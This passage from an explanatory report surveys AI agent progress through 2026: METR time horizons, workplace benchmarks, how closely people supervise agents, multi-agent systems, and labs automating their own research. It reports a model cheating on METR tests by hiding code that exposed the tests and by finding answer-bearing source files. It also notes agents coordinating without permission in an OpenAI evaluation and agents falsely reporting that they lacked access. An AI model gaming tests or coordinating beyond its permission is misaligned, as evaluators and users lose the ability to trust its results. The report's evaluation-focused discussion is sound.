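METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the figure would have been about three hours by then, and if they had doubled every four months, about seven hours. Some of the lead over the four-month pace may come from a few publicly available tasks, though Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them. Without those tasks, METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost exactly the four-month pace. In May 2026 METR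 added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

In January 2026 a METR researcher forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A month later, after Opus 4.6, the researcher thought that forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The researcher also questioned whether the measure still makes sense at that length. It's almost impossible to divide an hour's debugging among several people, but companies routinely split month-long projects into parts. If agents could split work the same way, an agent that reliably handled two weeks of work might be able to handle projects of nearly any size. The researcher doubted that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on.

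### Why METR distrusts the highest values

Nobody can say with confidence whether an AI model reached a 24-hour horizon by September. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for these models. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's staff have urged people not to rely on the latest results. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't to estimate a horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit.

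Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. When it compared its estimates with actual times, it judged that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 20 hours might take five.

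The shape of the curve also affects the result. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR changed the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it now passed more tasks, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. The original 80% horizon must therefore have been a little over one hour, which is far more relevant than the 12-hour figure to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone.

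OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June because it often cheated. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) said it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested the same way. The model's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR didn't consider either number reliable. Cheating is also a practical problem for anyone who uses agents unsupervised, because a programmer who asks for code that passes the tests may get code that does nothing except pass them.

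The same proportional increase in the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found two-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, so an extrapolation that starts at 60 minutes avoids the worst of this problem.

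METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress on some abilities was still exponential, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of them useful.

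### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely carry a penalty for mistakes and never involve dealing with anyone else. METR itself listed these differences from real work, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. But they also found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that is also true of real work, the time horizon overstates the length of tasks that models can complete, but its growth rate is roughly right.

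The time horizon is also specific to software. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap had stayed the same, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would shrink to between seven and 18 minutes on such tasks. A person might need about that long to book a flight and a hotel, and agents that do this kind of task have been much less successful than coding agents.

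OpenAI has published the most useful data from real work, although it covers only OpenAI's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates are far lower than one would expect from METR's horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this and similar data from Google to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

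METR's formula allows a rough check. If we treat all the tasks in a group as having one length, near the middle of the group's range, OpenAI's numbers imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to two hours and 15 minutes in October. It doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but they agree with Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. OpenAI's agents seem to have become able to do longer jobs some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

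Part of the difference in level between METR's results and OpenAI's may come from whose time each one measures. METR times people who are new to a project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take an insider between 40 minutes and two hours and 24 minutes, a range that includes the 50 minutes implied by OpenAI's data for March. If OpenAI estimated task lengths for its own researchers, the two sets of results may conflict much less than Naam thinks. Employers, though, care about how long a task takes their own staff.

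Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested agents on 1,490 real assignments collected from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments included legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts, and each would take a person between hours and weeks. An agent passed only if it delivered a complete and correct product. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026) reported that the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of the assignments. It passed 8.6% of the hardest ones, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none of those.

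The strict Berkeley scoring gives a financial model with one wrong formula the same score as a blank spreadsheet, though a person might need only ten minutes to correct the formula. The test is therefore a good guide to whether agents can work without anyone checking, but a poor guide to how much time they save. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The Remote Labor Index tests Aschenbrenner's idea more directly, because it consists of paid remote jobs that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gathered 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, which had taken people about 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects.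 That score predates every model released in 2026, so it is only a starting point for measuring progress towards 2027.

### How closely people watch their agents

Tests measure what agents can do alone, not how much companies and users let them do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions. For Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025. That figure then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

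Anthropic concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It compared these longest turns, which it put at about 42 minutes for this purpose, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warned that the two numbers measure different things. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because if the agent works five times as fast as a person, it does three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes. The median of 45 seconds is more informative, since it shows how rarely people leave the agent alone for long.

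Experience changes how people supervise agents. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. Users still spend a lot of time with the tool, an average of 20 hours a week according to a later Anthropic study.

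Anthropic could see only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, from agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. A Claude model made these judgments, and Anthropic couldn't see whether someone checked the results later, so actual supervision may be higher.

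*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), which didn't depend on one AI company's data, found even tighter limits. It surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. It found that 68% of agents in regular use took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Builders named reliability as their biggest difficulty. Many had deliberately chosen simple agents they could control, so the ten-step figure reflects what companies trusted agents to do in 2025 more than what the models could do.

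### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user. The traveller going to Lisbon could have any of these roles:

| Level | User's role | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Gives every instruction, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Searches and plans together with the agent |
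| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions about dates and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Confirms the payment and deals with anything risky |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only stop the agent |

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, applied this scale to 30 well-known products. It placed chat products that can use tools at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were at levels 1 and 2 while a customer was setting them up and at levels 3 to 5 once they were running.

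Claude Code's level depends on its settings and its user. By default, it asks before each action and often offers a choice of approaches, which is closest to level 3. With automatic approval, it is nearer level 4. Most 2026 products that people use for serious work are probably at level 3 or 4, because someone still answers questions or approves the result.

The scale describes how much the designers let an agent do alone, not how well it works. A level 2 coding tool may work better than a level 4 browser agent, which can still get stuck on a drop-down menu. Outsiders often can't check whether it is wise to give an agent that much autonomy. For 25 of the 30 agents, the Index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests.

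### Virtual employees and remote workers

OpenAI's forecast of agents that work for several days has come closest to being met in programming. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude had worked for more than 30 hours without anyone stepping in and built an app similar to Slack. That demonstration came from the company that sells the model, and it lasted just over one day. In other work, some agents do run for days. Anthropic's study found that agents that check whether systems are working, send meeting reminders or watch an inbox were among the most independent. These agents satisfy the wording of OpenAI's forecast, but their tasks are simpler than an intern's.

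The year covered by Clinton's forecast ended in April 2026. Futurism called the forecast "dead wrong", citing security failures and publicity stunts, but gave no figures for how many companies had such employees. The verdict is right for most offices, though some of what he described had begun to appear. In November 2025 Microsoft announced Agent 365, which lets companies register agents and control what each can access, much as they do for staff. The forecast was partly met only in coding. Since May 2025 programmers have been able to assign a task on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to an agent that writes the change and submits it for review. The agent has a role and an identity, but a person still decides whether to accept its work.

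Aschenbrenner's forecast of an AI remote worker runs to the end of 2027. In coding, agents mainly fall short of that forecast on reliability. METR's tests included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably, according to Planned Obsolescence. A manager could expect a new programmer to finish nearly all such tasks eventually.

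An early version for other office work might resemble the agent Spoke expects by the summer of 2027, which could act as a very diligent junior manager on a planning application in Toronto. It would collect quotes from consultants, chase late reports and notice when a traffic study uses an outdated number of flats. People would handle the negotiations with the city, and Spoke would still approve the consultants and sign the contracts, which would make him an approver on Feng's scale.

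## Did groups of cooperating agents arrive when predicted?

One agent could do all the jobs on Spoke's planning application in turn, or several could divide them and work at the same time. Gartner expects a third of "agentic AI implementations" to combine agents with different skills by 2027. It expects networks of specialised agents to work across applications and business functions by 2028.

Neither deadline has passed. Gartner's original release, carried by IT-Online, also quoted its analyst Anushree Verma as expecting "multiagent ecosystems by 2029", a year later than the date in Gartner's list of stages. Gartner removed the year from her quote when it revised the release. Gartner didn't explain what counts as one implementation, which will matter a great deal to anyone checking the 2027 forecast.

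### How a group of agents works

In most of these systems a lead agent splits up the task and other agents, called subagents or workers, do the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how this works in Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's files:

1. The lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it, in case the conversation grows too long for the model to keep all of it in view.
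2. It starts several subagents, often three to five at once. It tells each one what to find, which tools to use and where its job ends.
3. The subagents search at the same time. Each has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and sends back only what it found useful.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more subagents if something is missing.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

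Anthropic asked a group of cooperating agents to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing up the companies, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Dividing work among agents is difficult. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had to add rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

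On Anthropic's internal test, the group did 90.2% better than a single agent running the same model as the group's lead. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 76%. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic found that, compared with a chat, a single agent used about four times as many tokens and a group about 15 times as many, so a group cost nearly four times as much as one agent. In a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so groups may do better mainly because they use more tokens.

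### What connection standards add

Agents also need ways to reach tools and one another. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI products to tools. A hotel chain, for example, can run a program called an MCP server that lists the available actions, such as searching for or booking a room, and the information each action needs. Any AI product that supports MCP can read the list, choose an action and receive the result. Connecting 10 AI products to 20 services takes 200 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 30 with one, because each product and each service has to support it just once.

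Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents from different developers work together. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to contact it. Another agent can then send it a task, answer its questions and collect the result without knowing how it works. The traveller's agent could use A2A to ask the hotel's agent for four nights in May and leave the rest to that agent, whereas with MCP it would operate the hotel's booking system itself.

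The two standards help with several of the obstacles that Nwana and Ndumu described in 1999, including finding services and connecting to old databases. They don't guarantee good descriptions, however. Anthropic found that descriptions of tools offered through MCP varied widely in quality, and that a bad one could lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach. The standards also don't establish who pays if the two agents book the wrong week.

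### From AutoGPT to 30,000 agents

People were experimenting with groups of agents well before Gartner's forecast. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had written about "bureaucracies" of AI models in a 2021 scenario. AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop, letting the model set its own subtasks and start other copies of itself to help. It attracted enormous attention but often got stuck repeating the same steps. Later that year, researchers released MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which copies of a model played roles at a software company, such as product manager, programmer and tester.

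Useful products followed in 2025. Willison (2025) had doubted that several agents were worth the complexity, but wrote that Anthropic's account of Research had persuaded him. He had also found that Claude Code was already handing some of its research to a subagent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that programmers can now turn on subagents in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex with one sentence. It cites a project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system's core.

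In July 2026, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used about 50 agent workflows to port it to another programming language, Rust. This kind of task suits agents unusually well because they can compare the new version with the old one at every step. Anthropic, which owns Bun, has also reported about 30,000 agents running simultaneously on one of its internal platforms. That figure doesn't show how many of them cooperate, and if each agent had a separate job, they wouldn't be a multi-agent system.

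OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, and in late January a social network called Moltbook opened for its agents, with people supposed only to read. Moltbook soon claimed about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind them, an average of 88 agents each, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Moltbook showed that agents with many different owners could exchange messages on one site, but it is poor evidence that they could do a job together, since most of them were only chatting.

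One company's experience suggests that OpenClaw was far from providing a dependable workforce. Every, a media and software company, gave each employee an agent built on OpenClaw (Every, 2026). Some agents wrongly reported that they had no access to an application, and one interrupted a discussion after months of silence. Each employee had to repair their own agent when it broke. By May, Every had decided to build agents that whole teams would share, so that one person could maintain each agent for everybody.

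Agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to: in a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, they coordinated without permission.

### When several agents beat one

A group usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to control for the extra computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and groups the same limit on total steps. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. The ranges below show how four kinds of group compared with one agent on five of the six sets of tasks.

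| Task | Change in success compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software problems | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. The best groups succeeded at 63% of this work, compared with 35% for a single agent. The Minecraft tasks divide poorly. A single agent built one kind of wall by looking up the recipe and placing the stones. A group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

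Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results and they tested just 20 software problems per combination. They calculated that groups amplified errors 17.2 times when their members worked independently, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The groups' actual error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

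A group's advantage often disappears when the single model gets a second chance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage vanished when the single model could answer several times and submit its most common answer. One of the studies shows how this happens:

- One model answering once got 67.0% right on average.
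- Five agents that debated their answers got 71.5%.
- A simple vote among five separate answers got 74.7%.

The debate looks like a gain of 4.5 points until one sees that voting without any discussion gains more. It also costs more than the vote. If K agents debate for T rounds, and in each round after the first they read one another's latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

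KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

r is the share of tokens in one attempt that belongs to the answer rather than the question. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 10 = 20, so the debate uses as many tokens as 20 attempts but does worse than a vote among five.

*PACE* also includes a proof that discussion cannot add information if every agent has seen the same material. Discussion can still help a model think, but so can letting one model think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that one agent did better than a group on questions that require combining several facts when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. Anthropic's subagents, by contrast, each read different web pages, so they had new information to give the lead agent.

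These results apply less well to large projects. Nobody can take a majority vote among five different programs of 10,000 lines each, and a long project may not fit in one agent's context window.

### Building whole programs

Two studies from late 2026 tested current models on this kind of project. Both used ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild a program from only its documentation and a copy they can run. Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the original.

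Lyu and colleagues let the main agent in Codex decide whether to use subagents. On randomly chosen tasks from ProgramBench and a similar benchmark, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain for Ultra, OpenAI's multi-agent mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 91.9% on another coding benchmark, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary version.

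Some gains were much larger than the average. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. With subagents, it reached 77%. But a single agent reached 75% when its instructions included one extra sentence telling it to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% by itself, and subagents added only two points. The group contributed largely by doing extra checking, which newer models do more of without being told.

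The strongest evidence for groups comes from very long tasks. Lyu and colleagues made both a group and a single agent keep working on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, the group overtook the single agent late in the run, except where its code broke. The group had divided its code into more files and shorter functions, while the single agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. The group's runs cost about $500 on average, while a single agent that stopped when it thought it had finished cost less than $20.

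In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) were more positive about teams, although theirs cost three to seven times as much as one agent. They found that extra agents helped most with planning. Workers explored how the original program behaved, and then the lead agent wrote and checked all the code itself. This worked as well as using workers at every stage and cost half as much. Adding agents to write or test code stopped helping beyond about four, partly because the lead had to combine more and more files.

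Teams didn't save time either. A team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as one agent when the lead waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long even when they all worked at once.

On ProgramBench, Lyu and colleagues found the gain concentrated on hard tasks, while Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy ones. The results may differ because of how soon the single agents stopped. In Samway's experiments, they used their tools only about 20 times per task, so even an easy program may have needed more checking than they did.

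### How groups fail

The best-known study of failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 1,600 records of runs by seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and identified 14 types of failure. The systems failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks, according to a summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). The most common failures were repeating a step (15.7%), taking an action that didn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). A single agent can also make these mistakes, so better models should reduce them even if agents don't get better at working together.

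In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the failures that come from cooperation. They had two agents each add a new feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. A computer then merged their changes and tested both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of one agent that built both features. Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents left questions unanswered, broke promises about which code they would change, and overwrote work that they wrongly assumed would merge cleanly.

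This was a hard test, because Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features that affect the same code and put neither agent in charge. In a follow-up in May, CooperBench (2026) tested a team with a lead agent, which resolved most of the conflicts. Of the tasks the team still failed, 87% ended in a broken or incomplete merge. The lead had become a single point of failure, and the main difficulty was now combining the agents' code.

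Adding more agents makes this harder. If every agent reads every other agent's work, four agents have 12 messages to read in each round and eight have 56. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as a group grows, while token use rises with the square of the number of agents. Going from one agent to eight lowered accuracy by 27% on some logic and algebra problems, although those tests used Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly old model.

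### Cooperation inside one product

Gartner's forecast is about the share of all agent projects in 2027 that will use groups of agents made by one company, and nobody has published a good measurement of that share. Judged by release date, these groups arrived earlier than Gartner expected. Researchers demonstrated them in 2023, and Anthropic was selling a product in 2025.

The forecast will probably come true if a project counts whenever its software can start subagents. Codex and Claude Code both can, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study of autonomy. The forecast looks much less certain if a project must routinely combine agents with different skills. Subagents are often copies of the same model with different instructions, and it's debatable whether that gives them different skills. Companies also have a good reason to use a single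 agent, since a group may cost three times as much for a few points of improvement. If single agents keep getting better at checking their own work, companies will have even less reason to use groups for ordinary tasks, and may use them mostly for wide searches and very long projects.

None of the tests suggests that a group of agents can work without human supervision. A lead agent that checks its workers' output catches some mistakes, but a person still has to check whether the lead merged that output correctly.

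### Networks across companies

Gartner's 2028 forecast requires only that agents cooperate across applications and business functions, so agents in a single company's sales, finance and support software could satisfy it without doing business with other companies' agents. That seems achievable by 2028 in companies that already use agents widely, and MCP and A2A remove much of the technical work.

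Users may also get the benefit without a network of agents. The company Every built a tool that works across four applications. Each week it reads customers' complaints in one, traces the likely cause in another, files a report in a third and alerts the right employee in the fourth. The applications come from different companies, but they don't each need their own agent, because one agent with access to all four can do the job.

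Networks in which each company has its own agent, like the one Nwana and Ndumu imagined for their traveller, are at a much earlier stage. Very little public evidence shows such agents routinely doing business with one another for real money. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity suggests the difficulty is partly commercial. Tests of cooperation are also discouraging. Agents in CooperBench broke their promises even to a partner that shared their goal, whereas an airline's agent would have the different goal of selling the traveller a more expensive ticket.

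## Have AI systems begun to do research on their own by the promised dates?

AI research is one of the likelier places for agents to work independently. OpenAI and Anthropic own the models and computers that their research agents need, their engineers can step in when something breaks, and the agents don't have to bargain with another company's agents. Both companies have set dates for agents to do research on their own.

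| Promise | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: systems that can figure out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 |
| OpenAI: an automated research "intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI", which matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Anthropic: Claude "pioneers", finding solutions that would have taken teams years | February 2025 | 2027 |
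| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 |

These promises cover different kinds of work. Suppose an AI company wants its model to make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. A system might contribute a discovery, such as a proof that one popular training method can never fix the problem. It might do a directed task, such as when a researcher tells it to train small models on three sets of data and report which set leads to the fewest mistakes. Or it might run the research programme, deciding to give arithmetic three months of computing time, noticing in week two that its approach won't work, and choosing a better one.

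A system can be good at one of these and bad at the others. Altman's forecast for 2026 only requires a system to make a discovery, and OpenAI's intern would only have to carry out tasks under direction. Anthropic's "powerful AI" would have to do all three.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman set the two OpenAI deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described them as internal goals that the company planned around, and said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which quotes him, says it is unclear to what extent the goals were predictions or ambitions.

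On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. The company defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that finished only one in ten three-day tasks could satisfy it.

Much of the published evidence is about how heavily staff use agents. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation was also running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours, which is roughly one agent per person running day and night. This total includes agents' time whether or not their work succeeds. eWeek similarly says the figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands over, not how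 many researchers the agents could replace.

The success rates, which are more informative, rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a task of a few days is several times longer. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the reported rates may be too high or too low.

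Interventions don't disqualify the intern, since OpenAI's definition includes human direction and human interns need help too. The claim is probably true as worded, but OpenAI published no outside check. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the same company had set the goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while the project's code runs to thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

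OpenAI now says that even the automated researcher due in March 2028 would work under human supervision. That is a lower standard than "automated" suggests, and much lower than Anthropic's standard for powerful AI.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale that Epoch AI devised. Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explain the scale's upper levels. In the examples below, a hypothetical model has stopped improving during training.

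| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close direction | A researcher tells Claude which records to check, then which fix to try |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a brief instruction, while a person supervises | A researcher asks Claude to find and fix the cause, then reviews the fix |
| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole task, including finding the problem and putting the solution into use | Claude notices the problem, fixes it and restarts the training |

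By August, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" therefore describes a role close to that of a capable employee with a manager, not one in which Claude decides what Anthropic should study.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

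Using Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make progress look more sudden than it was, because a fairly small improvement would raise the share sharply if many tasks were already close to AL4's threshold of Claude doing "most" of the work. The share also doesn't measure how much each task matters, and a single decision about how to train the next model may matter more than hundreds of repairs.

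Anthropic says it publishes the index to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. In June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable.

### What outsiders found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's claims have had more outside scrutiny than OpenAI's. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from mid-August to late October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

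The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. That share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

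METR's interviews suggested that staff mostly use the models as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

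Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls. Those using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

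Both figures could still be roughly right. Redwood Research had estimated in late 2025 that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and the tasks AI does worst take up a growing share of their time. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a 1.7-fold speedup for the company would fit that estimate well, but the evidence is weak and the match may be a coincidence.

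Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other companies go faster. METR also noted that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

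METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic, which had made the boldest forecast, may therefore have described its current position too cautiously.

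### Two papers, two rejections

Companies mostly measure how AI speeds up people. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could replace them on a project. They used what they call a shadow evaluation:

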